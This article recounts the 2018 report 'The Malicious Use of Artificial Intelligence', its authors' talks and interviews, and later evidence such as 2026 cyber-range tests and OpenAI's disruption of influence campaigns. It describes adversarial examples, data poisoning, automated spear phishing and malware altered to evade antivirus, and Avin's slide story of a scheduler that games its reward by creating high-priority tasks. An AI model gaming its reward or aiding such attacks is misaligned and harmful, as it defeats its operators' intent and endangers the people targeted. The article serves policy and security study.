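# "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018): launch talks, interviews and reception

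## The report and its release in February 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and states might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm, and on what researchers and governments could do about it. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, led the work with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to civilisation and human survival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's executive director, was a co-author and one of the report's main spokespeople in the press. The authors published the report online on 20 February 2018, exactly a year after the end of the workshop that led to it.

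### The Oxford workshop

Brundage and Avin co-chaired that workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Their two institutes organised it with the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also based in Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. They asked these experts to consider automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the political problems of who owns and regulates advanced AI systems.

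The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that emphasised little-studied risks. In the afternoon the participants split into groups, first to work through security domains and scenarios, then to look for defences. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. The meeting ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Many participants doubted that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, would work for AI systems as complex as modern ones, and this collective opinion was published.

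An appendix lists 36 participants, 16 of whom became co-authors. The participants include staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft Research, academics in law and computer science, and people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. No participant is listed with a police force, intelligence service or government department, although people in counter-terrorism and law enforcement had been invited. The authors later recommended bringing more kinds of people into the discussion.

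Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, then sent it to all the attendees and to additional specialists. In its entry for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre for the Governance of AI lists the institutions behind the final text as the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for a New American Security and nine others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for part of the work. Avin described the findings in public before the report appeared. One such talk, EA Global's *Shahar Avin* (2017), took place "just before a big report comes out", according to its notice.

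### What the report covers

In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Cussins (2018) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the authors had looked at "ways in which people could do deliberate harm with AI". This scope excludes accidents, which a separate body of research addresses. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, lecture slides from the week after the release, Avin (2018) called the field concerned with malicious use "AI security" and the one concerned with accidents "AI safety". The authors considered only technologies that already existed or seemed likely within five years (Cussins, 2018).

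A central term is "dual-use", which describes anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The authors apply it broadly to AI, which they compare to human intelligence in this respect. A program that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives. If that is right, researchers cannot solve the problem simply by declining to build harmful systems, because much useful work can also enable harm. The authors allow that some lines of research may call for special caution.

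"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on or through computer systems, such as automated hacking. Physical security covers attacks that injure people or damage property, for instance with drones. Political security covers surveillance, persuasion and deception that damage political life, such as propaganda using faked video.

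The report's reasoning is largely about cost. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" calls an AI system "efficient" if, once trained, it can do a task more quickly or cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. Facial recognition is both, because after the initial development an operator can run it on many camera feeds for far less than the wages of human analysts. If an attack depends on skilled labour, efficiency increases the number of people who can afford to mount it, and scalability lets those who could already mount it do so much more often. As the price falls, attackers also have reason to target victims who were previously not worth their time.

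Automation can also hide attackers' identities and spare them the sight of their victims, which may make some people readier to attack. Software and research findings spread fast, and other groups often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misreads them. The authors therefore conclude that, unless defences keep up, existing threats will grow, new ones will appear, and the typical attack will become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the same broad trends to David Hulme, publisher of the magazine *Vision*, in an interview that appeared as Hulme's *Artificial Intelligence*.

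The report illustrates these claims with short fictional scenarios that are "not intended to be definitive forecasts." Some might not be technically possible within five years, and others might be possible but never happen.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" takes no firm position on whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead. Its authors expect defences to win where a solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the existing incentives of companies and researchers, as with spam filtering by large email providers. They are less optimistic about manipulation, because people will probably be harder to secure than computers, and about attribution, because attacks that victims cannot trace could lead to a steady run of low- and medium-level attacks that erodes trust. They acknowledge many disagreements among themselves but do not consider these a reason to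 delay precautions.

### The four recommendations

The authors address four high-level recommendations to policymakers, AI researchers and others with a stake in the matter. In plain words:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to understand malicious uses of AI, prevent them and limit the damage.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
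3. The field should look for good practice in areas with longer experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt what fits.
4. A wider range of experts and affected groups should take part in the discussion.

These requests are modest, and Cussins points out that the authors meant them to draw attention to areas for investigation rather than to serve as specific technical or policy proposals. The report's four areas for further research are more substantial: lessons from cybersecurity, the openness of AI research (which Brundage later discussed in interviews), a culture of responsibility among researchers, and new technical and policy defences.

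The report is most concrete on cybersecurity. The authors wanted AI developers to borrow practices such as red teaming, in which an organisation has its own experts attack its systems to find weak points. Another was responsible disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before making it public. On disclosure, they mostly left questions: whom a researcher should notify about a flaw in a widely used algorithm, how long before publication, and what would count as a "patch" for a machine-learning system. They also asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, in which case private warnings might be unnecessary.

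"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also considers failures in the history of dual-use technology. AI resembles cryptography in that both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. Governments might therefore try the export controls they had once applied to encryption. Those controls had caused difficulties, and the authors thought AI policy should avoid them or at least use them very cautiously.

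### The release

The authors released the report online on 20 and 21 February 2018. They posted it on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and set up a dedicated website where anyone could download it. The Future of Humanity Institute's publications list directed readers to that site, and the Cambridge centre dated its publication page 21 February.

OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company, published a post on the first day by Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who had all co-written the report and attended the Oxford workshop. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) described the report as the outcome of "almost a year of sustained work" with the other institutions. It reduced the recommendations to three, which were to acknowledge that AI is dual-use, learn from cybersecurity, and broaden the discussion. The report's first recommendation, closer work between policymakers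 and researchers, became part of the advice on dual-use. That advice was the most specific in the post. It raised the idea of assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing some results only with trusted organisations, suggestions that applied to OpenAI's own research.

The post's writers described the scenarios less exactly. They mention attackers "hacking a cleaning robot" to carry explosives to an important person. In the report, someone pays cash for a robot of the same make as a ministry's own cleaning robots and slips it in among them with a bomb inside, with no hacking involved. The difference is small, but the report's version illustrates dual use better because the attacker needs only an ordinary commercial product.

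The University of Cambridge's press office wrote for a wider public and in stronger terms. Its *Global AI experts sound the alarm* (2018) calls the report "a clarion call for governments and corporations worldwide" and refers to a "clear and present danger". It includes statements from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Brundage.

Ó hÉigeartaigh called AI "a game changer" and said that the world "could become fraught with day-to-day hazards" from its misuse. "For many decades hype outstripped fact in terms of AI and machine learning," he said, but he thought this was no longer true. The remedies he named were software and hardware that are harder to hack, with laws and international regulations to go with them. A longer version of his statement appeared in the trade press. In *Financier Worldwide*, Summerfield quotes him calling the report "a call-to-action for governments, institutions, and individuals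 across the globe".

Brundage emphasized capability. He said that AI systems often go well past human performance once they reach it, so it was "troubling, but necessary" to think about superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion and physical target identification. He added that a system that performs worse than a person can still be dangerous if it scales much better than human labour, a point closer to the report's main argument.

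The Cambridge story differs from the report on timing. In it, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the authors had imagined the world "in the next five to ten years", and the press office wrote of "the coming decade". The report limits the technologies it considers to about five years ahead, although its chapter on the balance between attack and defence looks further. The difference affects when the forecasts can be checked, because five years from publication ended in February 2023 and ten years run to February 2028.

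Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hulme that the authors had feared accusations of scaremongering, which was "very much not our intention", and that many of them developed AI themselves and wanted to secure its benefits. The press office's headline about sounding the alarm gave some grounds for that fear.

### Public appearances

There is no public record of a launch event or panel in London, Oxford, Cambridge or Washington, or of a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh devoted to the report. He did tell Hulme, in an undated interview, that all the authors had been invited to speak on the findings, and that he had just come back from a meeting with UN experts organised by the United Nations University. This may have been the 22 June conference in New York covered in the International Peace Institute's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The director of the university's New York office gave a welcome address there,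 and Ó hÉigeartaigh's session was about an AI race between states.

Some of the presentations were to officials and specialists. In its *Six Month Report* (2018), which covers the six months to May 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted "extensive policy-maker interest" in its publications, including its work on malicious use. Its next half-yearly report lists undated presentations by Avin to the UK Cabinet Office, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, the Dutch Embassy and a Stockholm workshop on nuclear risk. Avin also spoke alongside his co-author Joanna Bryson at an event in the UK Parliament on making AI safe.

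Appearances with a date, up to May 2018, include:

- Shahar Avin, EA Global, talk posted 3 November 2017
- Shahar Avin, University of Cambridge computer science lecture, Avin's slides dated 1 March 2018
- Shahar Avin, with Victoria Krakovna, on the podcast episode *Navigating AI Safety*, from the Future of Life Institute, dated 30 March 2018 in Metacast's listing

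## Shahar Avin's talks and the three kinds of threat

Shahar Avin previewed the paper's findings in 2017 at Effective Altruism Global, a conference series for a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most useful ways to do good.

The talk was titled "Near-term AI security risks, and what to do about them". According to EA Global, Avin covered technical, institutional and research agendas for dealing with threats to digital, physical and political security, so the authors had chosen their three domains more than three months before publication. He had also touched on political security that September, in an interview for NonProphets, a podcast run by "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events). Most of the topics listed in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Shahar Avin on NonProphets podcast* (2017) concern the more distant prospect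 of AI with general abilities like a person's, and whether anyone could control it.

In March 2018, Avin appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast with Victoria Krakovna, one of the institute's founders. The 58-minute episode covered accidents as well as misuse. The institute's list of topics includes spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and why machine-learning systems are so easy to fool. The guests also discussed Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy then in the news for its use of Facebook users' data, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The last topic listed is why AI is still worth developing.

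### The grid in the Cambridge lecture

Avin's Cambridge slides begin with a grid that divides the risks of AI by cause, into accidents and malicious use, and by time, into near term and long term. For near-term accidents, he lists two technical works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). For long-term accidents, he lists *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is the only entry under near-term malicious use, and the box for long-term malicious use contains a sad face.

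Avin's slides use a story to illustrate an accident. A technology company trains a system to allocate computing tasks among its machines and rewards it for finishing high-priority tasks quickly. The system does well in tests, but some months after launch it begins to run out of memory, and an engineer switches it to a setting that gives it more capacity as its load grows. The system then creates more and more high-priority tasks in a feedback loop. Nobody in the story intends harm, and there is no intruder for a security team to find. Avin's heading for the long-term version of this problem is "Competence, not malice".

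The grid's columns partly overlap, because an attacker can exploit the same weakness that could cause an accident. Avin lists "adversaries" among the near-term accident problems, since a robust system has to cope with hostile surroundings, and also lists adversarial examples among the malicious uses.

For long-term malicious use the slides offer only headings: race dynamics, the distribution of power, the prediction of human behaviour, and surveillance everywhere. The report leaves most of this out. Brundage and colleagues exclude races in which competitors without malicious aims cut corners on safety, and they set aside mass unemployment and other indirect effects, while calling such threats "real, important, and urgent". Avin discussed the longer term elsewhere, for instance on a panel with Bostrom that the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes.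 (An APPG is an informal cross-party group in the UK Parliament.)

### How AI changes attacks

Avin summarizes the report's general argument on one slide with three headings: novel attacks, the scale and diffusion of attacks, and the character of attacks. These headings match the three changes that Brundage and colleagues predict.

Falling costs account for most of the expansion of existing threats. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the psychological effect of distance with military drone operators, who are far from the people they kill but still have to watch them and pull the trigger. Many develop post-traumatic stress, which suggests that people who now hold back might attack if software did the watching and the shooting. This evidence concerns soldiers acting under orders, though, and it is a guess that distance would affect criminals or terrorists in the same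 way. AI is also not the only cause of the expansion. The Islamic State had already used cheap hobby drones, flown by human pilots, to attack from the air.

New threats come from two properties of AI systems. One is that they can do things people cannot. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech software was learning to. No team of pilots could choose a path for every drone in a large swarm. The other is that AI systems can act where no operator can reach them, such as on a computer cut off from every network or in a vehicle under water.

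The other property is that AI systems fail in ways people do not. Someone might alter a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car would not recognise it, though a human driver still would. If many robots depend on one central system, or run identical copies of the same system, a single attack could make them all fail at once. The paper's worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which might then fire on civilians or on their own side.

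The claim about character rests on a trade-off. Ordinary phishing, which sends the same bait to thousands of people, very rarely succeeds and is profitable only because of its volume. Spear phishing works better but takes hours of research on each victim. Attackers have therefore had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones, and AI weakens this trade-off. Similarly, if software can sort through potential victims with little effort, an attacker can pick out the rich or the members of one political group. Attacks also become harder to attribute because the attacker can be absent. Avin's slide groups distance with attribution under character, whereas the report uses distance mainly to explain why attacks would become more common.

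The division into digital, physical and political security has had some use outside the report. The speaker in *AGI Safety*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduces the kinds of AI misuse with a taxonomy credited to Brundage, starting with digital security.

### Digital security

Avin sorts digital attacks by target. Spear phishing targets people, automated discovery of software flaws targets computer systems, and adversarial examples and data poisoning target AI. Data poisoning means slipping misleading examples into the data a system learns from.

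In the report's spear-phishing scenario, Jackie manages a security robot that its maker guarantees to be hack-proof. An AI system works out from her online profile and other public information that she likes model trains. An advertisement for a train set then appears on her Facebook page, and the brochure she requests carries malware that steals her password for the robot. The guarantee may well have been sound, since the attackers never needed to break the robot's own security. A freelancer still builds the final attack from the profile that the AI has produced. Brundage and colleagues go further in their general discussion, suggesting that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

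They had some experimental support. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a system that read people's Twitter posts and wrote each person a message with a link. Bobby Filar, a co-author of the report and then principal data scientist at the security company Endgame, described the experiment on the podcast Research Saturday on 12 May 2018. According to the transcript, The CyberWire's *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said a few hours of programming raised effectiveness from "five to ten percent" to "sixty to seventy percent". He also said the researchers tried it on "a bunch of their friends", so the figure is a weak guide to how strangers would respond.

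Filar said there had been no outright use of AI in cyberattacks because simple methods still worked and cost less. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" similarly reports no known publicly documented AI-based attack, but notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a phishing email. Filar expected attackers to turn to machine learning as defenders used it to block the easy attacks, because they would then have to become more sophisticated.

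Filar, his colleague Hyrum Anderson and researchers at "UVA" had tested one version of this. Their program altered a piece of malicious software, showed it to an antivirus system, and used the result to choose the next alteration. Filar compared it to a student who tries to get into a bar with a hat, then a beard, and finally a fake ID. As a defence, he proposed training the antivirus system on the disguised samples as well. He called this "conceptual right now" but could easily imagine attackers doing it in twelve to twenty-four months, if they thought it worth the trouble. He told The CyberWire that the report's authors were split on whether the outlook was good or bad.

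Automated hacking was still weak when the report was written. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, and the winner did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues thought hacking tools would eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time".

Tests from 2026 show how far the technology has advanced since then. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy. The institute's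 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this range as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every attempt.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. That is less than ten dollars an hour for work that once needed a skilled intruder, and the 2018 report's argument depends on this kind of fall in cost. The result also goes beyond one of the 2018 scenarios, in which criminals use AI to find software flaws and infect hundreds of millions of devices but fully patched systems mostly resist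 the attack, because Zero Energy had been designed to resist attack.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 points out. A criminal using the public version would face the safeguards and perhaps an alert security team. The test is therefore strong evidence that the capability exists, but it shows little about how often anyone uses it. It also has no bearing on spear phishing, because there was nobody to deceive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

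### Physical security

The physical scenario is told as an interim report by investigators on the murder of a fictional German finance minister by a cleaning robot carrying a bomb. The robot cleans alongside the ministry's own robots until it recognises the minister, then approaches and explodes. The investigators trace it to the shop that sold it, but no further.

In this story, AI lets the robot pass as one of many by doing ordinary chores, and it picks out the victim. The killer can be far away when the bomb goes off. AI does not supply the bomb, and Brundage and colleagues name control of explosives as one of the better defences, since developed countries already restrict them reasonably well.

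Most of the report's chapter on physical threats is about drones. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that "this threat exists independently of AI", because groups such as the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones flown by people. Autonomy would let one person launch many drones at once, and would help where a jammer blocks the pilot's signal. Much of the software was already free to download in 2018, including programs for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating groups of machines.

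"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders in the near term, again because of cost. Radar, lasers and nets can protect an airport or a military base, but nobody can afford to install them wherever crowds gather, and a defence that costs far more per shot than the drone it stops will lose in the long run. Physical defence has no equivalent of a large email provider, which can filter spam for everyone at once. The supply chain was the most promising place to intervene. One company, DJI, had about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, so rules for a few manufacturers could make most drones harder to tamper with. The paper was doubtful that arms-control talks would stop a determined non-state group.

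This forecast is harder to check than the digital one. A rise in drone attacks would not confirm it, because cheap hardware and human pilots could produce the same rise. Better evidence would come from attacks in which software found the target or steered the machine without a pilot, but a wrecked drone may not reveal whether this happened. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also warns that attackers could take over service robots remotely. Models that can break into a well-built company network, as in the AI Security Institute's test, make this more credible. The test did not involve robots or drones, though, and it does not confirm the main prediction of autonomous attacks by small groups. The report itself cautions that much of robotics had changed far less in the preceding decade than image recognition or game playing.

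### Political security

Avin divides political threats by who is doing the harm. Governments can use AI to profile and surveil their own people, and others can use it to target a political community with manipulation and fake content.

The report's main political scenario is about surveillance. Avinash is angry about crime and corruption, partly because of fake news he believes. He writes long rants online, buys materials for a protest sign, and orders smoke bombs to set off at the end of a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him the "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When he objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

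Suppose the system judges 99.9 per cent of people correctly in a country of ten million, where a hundred people are planning violence. It will flag nearly all of the hundred, but it will also wrongly flag one in a thousand of everyone else, which is about ten thousand people. Roughly 99 of every 100 people the police visit will be innocent.

The scenario matches the paper's argument about cost. Brundage and colleagues write that states can already collect data on most of their citizens, but that many authoritarian governments find the data too expensive to use well. Software that picks out the leaders of a protest movement, or the few minutes of video an officer needs to watch, removes that obstacle.

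"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" said in 2018 that methods of recording and authentication still had an edge over forgery. It expected this edge to shrink and, once convincing fakes were common, politicians to be able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Filar thought the technology had already become easy to use. He told The CyberWire about a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele used a ready-made model from the internet to make Barack Obama appear to speak Peele's script. With such tools, Filar said, a person could have an idea, turn it into propaganda and be "done before lunch". The report says it is unclear how far political bots succeed in shaping opinion.

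OpenAI supplied some evidence on this in October 2026, when it banned the accounts behind two covert campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls a Russian operation in Latin America "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The Russians used an invented persona to run a supposed research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranians used seven fake journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications.

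The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. This use is the closest to the 2018 forecast of automated mass persuasion, but the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The fake journalists did better, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The Russian operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to bring fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted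 at that level.

The successful parts all went through real institutions. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The research centre's human employees appeared to have produced most of its material. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

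This supports the part of the forecast about cheaper labour and counts against the idea that volume alone would win an audience. Two campaigns are a small sample, though, and OpenAI can observe only its own service. Its findings would miss operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as well as a government that uses AI to watch people like Avinash.

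## Miles Brundage's interviews and the question of openness

In 2018 AI researchers published most of their work, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" asked whether they always should. An influence operation can run a model on its own computers only if somebody has published one. Brundage, a co-author, discussed openness and other parts of the report in podcast interviews that spring.

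On 6 March Brundage and Avin appeared on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, presented by Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency. Baker (2018) introduces the subject as the threat AI could pose as a result of the cybersecurity arms race, though the report covers more than that. He calls the conversation "mostly grounded", apart from his own contribution about a hacking AI sent by aliens. Maury Shenk, an adviser to the law firm Steptoe, asked many of the questions in London.

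*A.I. Policy and Public Perception*, a podcast episode from the start-up investor Y Combinator dated 25 April 2018, covers forecasting and publication at more length. Craig Cannon interviewed Brundage and Tim Hwang, director of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Hwang, who had attended the Oxford workshop while working on public policy at Google, disagreed with Brundage about openness.

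### Borrowed norms

Brundage told Cannon that AI was "a dual-use, or even omni-use technology", and that fields with the same problem, such as biotechnology and computer security, already had norms for it. Security researchers routinely practise responsible disclosure, but he said nobody had yet seriously discussed doing the same for adversarial examples.

Brundage asked listeners to imagine that millions of driverless cars all use the same image-recognition network, and that a researcher finds an adversarial example that fools it. If the researcher posts the finding online at once, someone could use it to cause "tens of thousands of car crashes", so he thought the manufacturers should hear about it first. He wanted "some sort of process" before publication, but he did not want such findings kept secret permanently.

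The comparison with software works only if manufacturers can act on the warning. A software company usually writes a patch while the researcher waits to publish. Brundage said elsewhere in the interview that in contests over adversarial examples "the offense generally wins", and that researchers did not really know how to make neural networks robust. A car company might therefore be warned of a flaw it cannot fix, although it could still take cars off the road. With a program for faking videos, there may be no manufacturer to warn, since the people at risk are those who will watch the fakes.

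### Forecasting from research papers

Both guests forecast misuse by reading new research. Brundage looked for applications that were about to become efficient enough for non-experts to use, for instance because software was learning to choose the technical settings that specialists still chose by hand. Hwang thought cloud services had already made the tools widely available and that most people lacked only the method, which a paper might supply. For the report, Brundage and his colleagues had also drawn on the judgement of specialists at the workshop.

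Brundage made only modest claims for AI forecasting. He said climate scientists combine their expertise in reports with error bars and confidence levels, while people in AI policy had done little more than survey experts. His own approach was to publish predictions and score them later. Asked for one on the spot, he gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would play the video game StarCraft at a superhuman level within three years.

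"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecast that fake video would become a greater threat as making it took less expertise. The forecast came true before the report was finished. In late 2017, people began to spread "deepfakes", pornographic videos with somebody else's face swapped in, and Brundage and his colleagues added a passage about them. They note that Reddit and other sites cracked down after heavy press coverage, which probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users.

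"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had the trend right, but its chapter on political security is mostly about propaganda and public debate, and the first popular use was pornography. In the interview, Hwang distinguished "the realm of what can be done" from the harder question of what people are likely to do, since almost every technology has terrible uses and only some of them catch on. Brundage agreed that this called for humility. He said people will find uses that nobody listed for a general-purpose tool if it is cheap and common, so he watched the research instead of trying to guess each application. This is sensible, but a paper does not show what attackers want or what their present methods cost them. Filar concluded from watching attackers that AI was absent from cyberattacks because simple methods still worked.

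Hwang also asked whether digital attacks would come before physical ones. Brundage's rule of thumb was that "stuff in the physical world is often harder". An attacker has to buy robots, hardware breaks, and perceiving a real street is much harder for a machine than perceiving a fixed set of images. Physical attacks also scale less well, because every extra drone costs money. He mentioned a new Skydio drone that could follow athletes through a forest, but doubted that just anyone could make it track a chosen person. These points are compatible with the report's forecast of an advantage for physical attackers, which rests on the cost of defence.

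The order mattered to Hwang because of how the public might react. One horrible crash might lead a country to outlaw self-driving cars, whereas people had shrugged off enormous data thefts. Brundage worried most about an attack that combined the scale of software with a human hacker's skill at finding new weaknesses.

### Four proposals on openness

Machine-learning researchers in 2018 commonly shared anything from a rough outline of a system to its full source code. Brundage and his colleagues suggested four ways to depart from this practice when the work was dangerous.

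Pre-publication risk assessment would add a step between finishing a piece of research and posting it. The researcher would consider what people could do with the new capability if everyone had it, then decide how much to release. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes a range of options, from a vague description of the achievement, through pseudocode (a program sketched in near-ordinary language), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power anyone else needs to reproduce the result, which slows down other scientists as well as criminals. The report's example is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would help fraudsters but which security testers might also want. Researchers who wait could also lose the credit for being first, so the report raises the possibility of institutions that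 would hold a paper back while protecting its writers' claim to priority.

Under central access licensing, a developer would offer the capability as a service without releasing the code. Customers would send requests to the developer's computers and accept its terms. The developer could limit how fast anyone used the system, which might make mass spear phishing unprofitable, and could take legal action against abusers. But it would have to run the service and find a way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Well-meaning researchers would be unable to study the underlying technology, and a determined attacker might still reconstruct the model from its answers. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought the resulting concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The arrangement would also offer no protection once outsiders could build an equally capable system.

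Another option was to share hazardous work, such as tools for automated hacking, only among trusted organisations. Members might have to show that they had good security routines and agree to random inspections by one another or by an outside agency. Companies already exchange news of cyberattacks through similar bodies. A researcher would get informed criticism from the group, and could publish later if the members found no danger. The drawbacks are a small readership and a good deal of supervision. People outside the group would be at a greater disadvantage, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left open who should qualify for membership.

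The remaining proposal was to study other dual-use fields, including chemistry, biology and nuclear technology. This would take little except time, unless AI researchers copied a bad rule. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" warned that they might copy export controls on encryption. It praised biologists' public debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat. If journals restrict only a handful of papers, as in biotechnology, science loses little. Computer security delays publication much more often and has needed institutions to balance the interests of researchers, companies and users.

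### The case for publishing

The same chapter defends openness, which Brundage and colleagues say lets researchers build on one another's work, encourages collaboration, and brings theoretical advances into many applications. Researchers generally have to reproduce a result before they can build on it, and an attacker would need the same details. Brundage and colleagues also accept that open-source software benefits from the number of people who examine it. Sharing within a trusted group would keep only a fraction of that benefit.

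Openness also helps defenders. Security testers may need a realistic voice imitator to find out whether a bank's staff would be fooled by one. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also praises CleverHans, a shared library for testing machine-learning systems by attacking them, as a basis for red teaming that anyone can join.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommends no particular restriction on publication. It asks whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings, and whether even a risk assessment would be premature while few critical systems used AI. Its stated aim is "to foster discussion". It also warns that a company might cite misuse as a pretext for protecting a commercial secret, and says that anyone who restricts publication should therefore give reasons in public. The executive summary is firmer, referring to "the need to reimagine norms and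 institutions around the openness of research", so someone who read only the summary could easily think the question was more settled than it is in the full report.

Brundage was closer to the cautious version when he spoke to Y Combinator. He said openness suited companies as well as the public, because researchers want to publish and companies want to recruit them. He thought people might reconsider openness if competition between great powers grew, safety problems became more obvious, or AI was catastrophically misused in cyberattacks.

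Hwang thought open publication should be the default and was not yet persuaded by the exceptions. He argued that everyone benefits from knowing what AI can do, including people whose main worry is misuse. If many researchers hold back, governments are "operating in the dark". The argument has particular force against Brundage because his forecasts depended on published papers, and a field that hid its most dangerous results would deprive him of the best evidence of what was coming.

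### GPT-2

OpenAI gave these ideas their first prominent test in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Brundage had joined the company by then. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, the company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore chose a staged release, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May, then one with 774 million. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out about nine months after the announcement.

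On the day of the announcement, Brundage, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a colleague who had also been at the Oxford workshop, recorded the podcast *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI did so explicitly because of misuse and said so publicly, hoping to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs". The 2018 report had called for this from anyone who restricted publication. He also applied the report's argument about scale to GPT-2, which wrote far faster than any person.

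Clark compared OpenAI to a manufacturer that launches a lawn mower by telling the press it leaks a little oil. He hoped journalists, who felt such faults got too little coverage, would start a better discussion. Askell's defence was that OpenAI had been honest, so people who disagreed with its decision could at least see how it had reached it.

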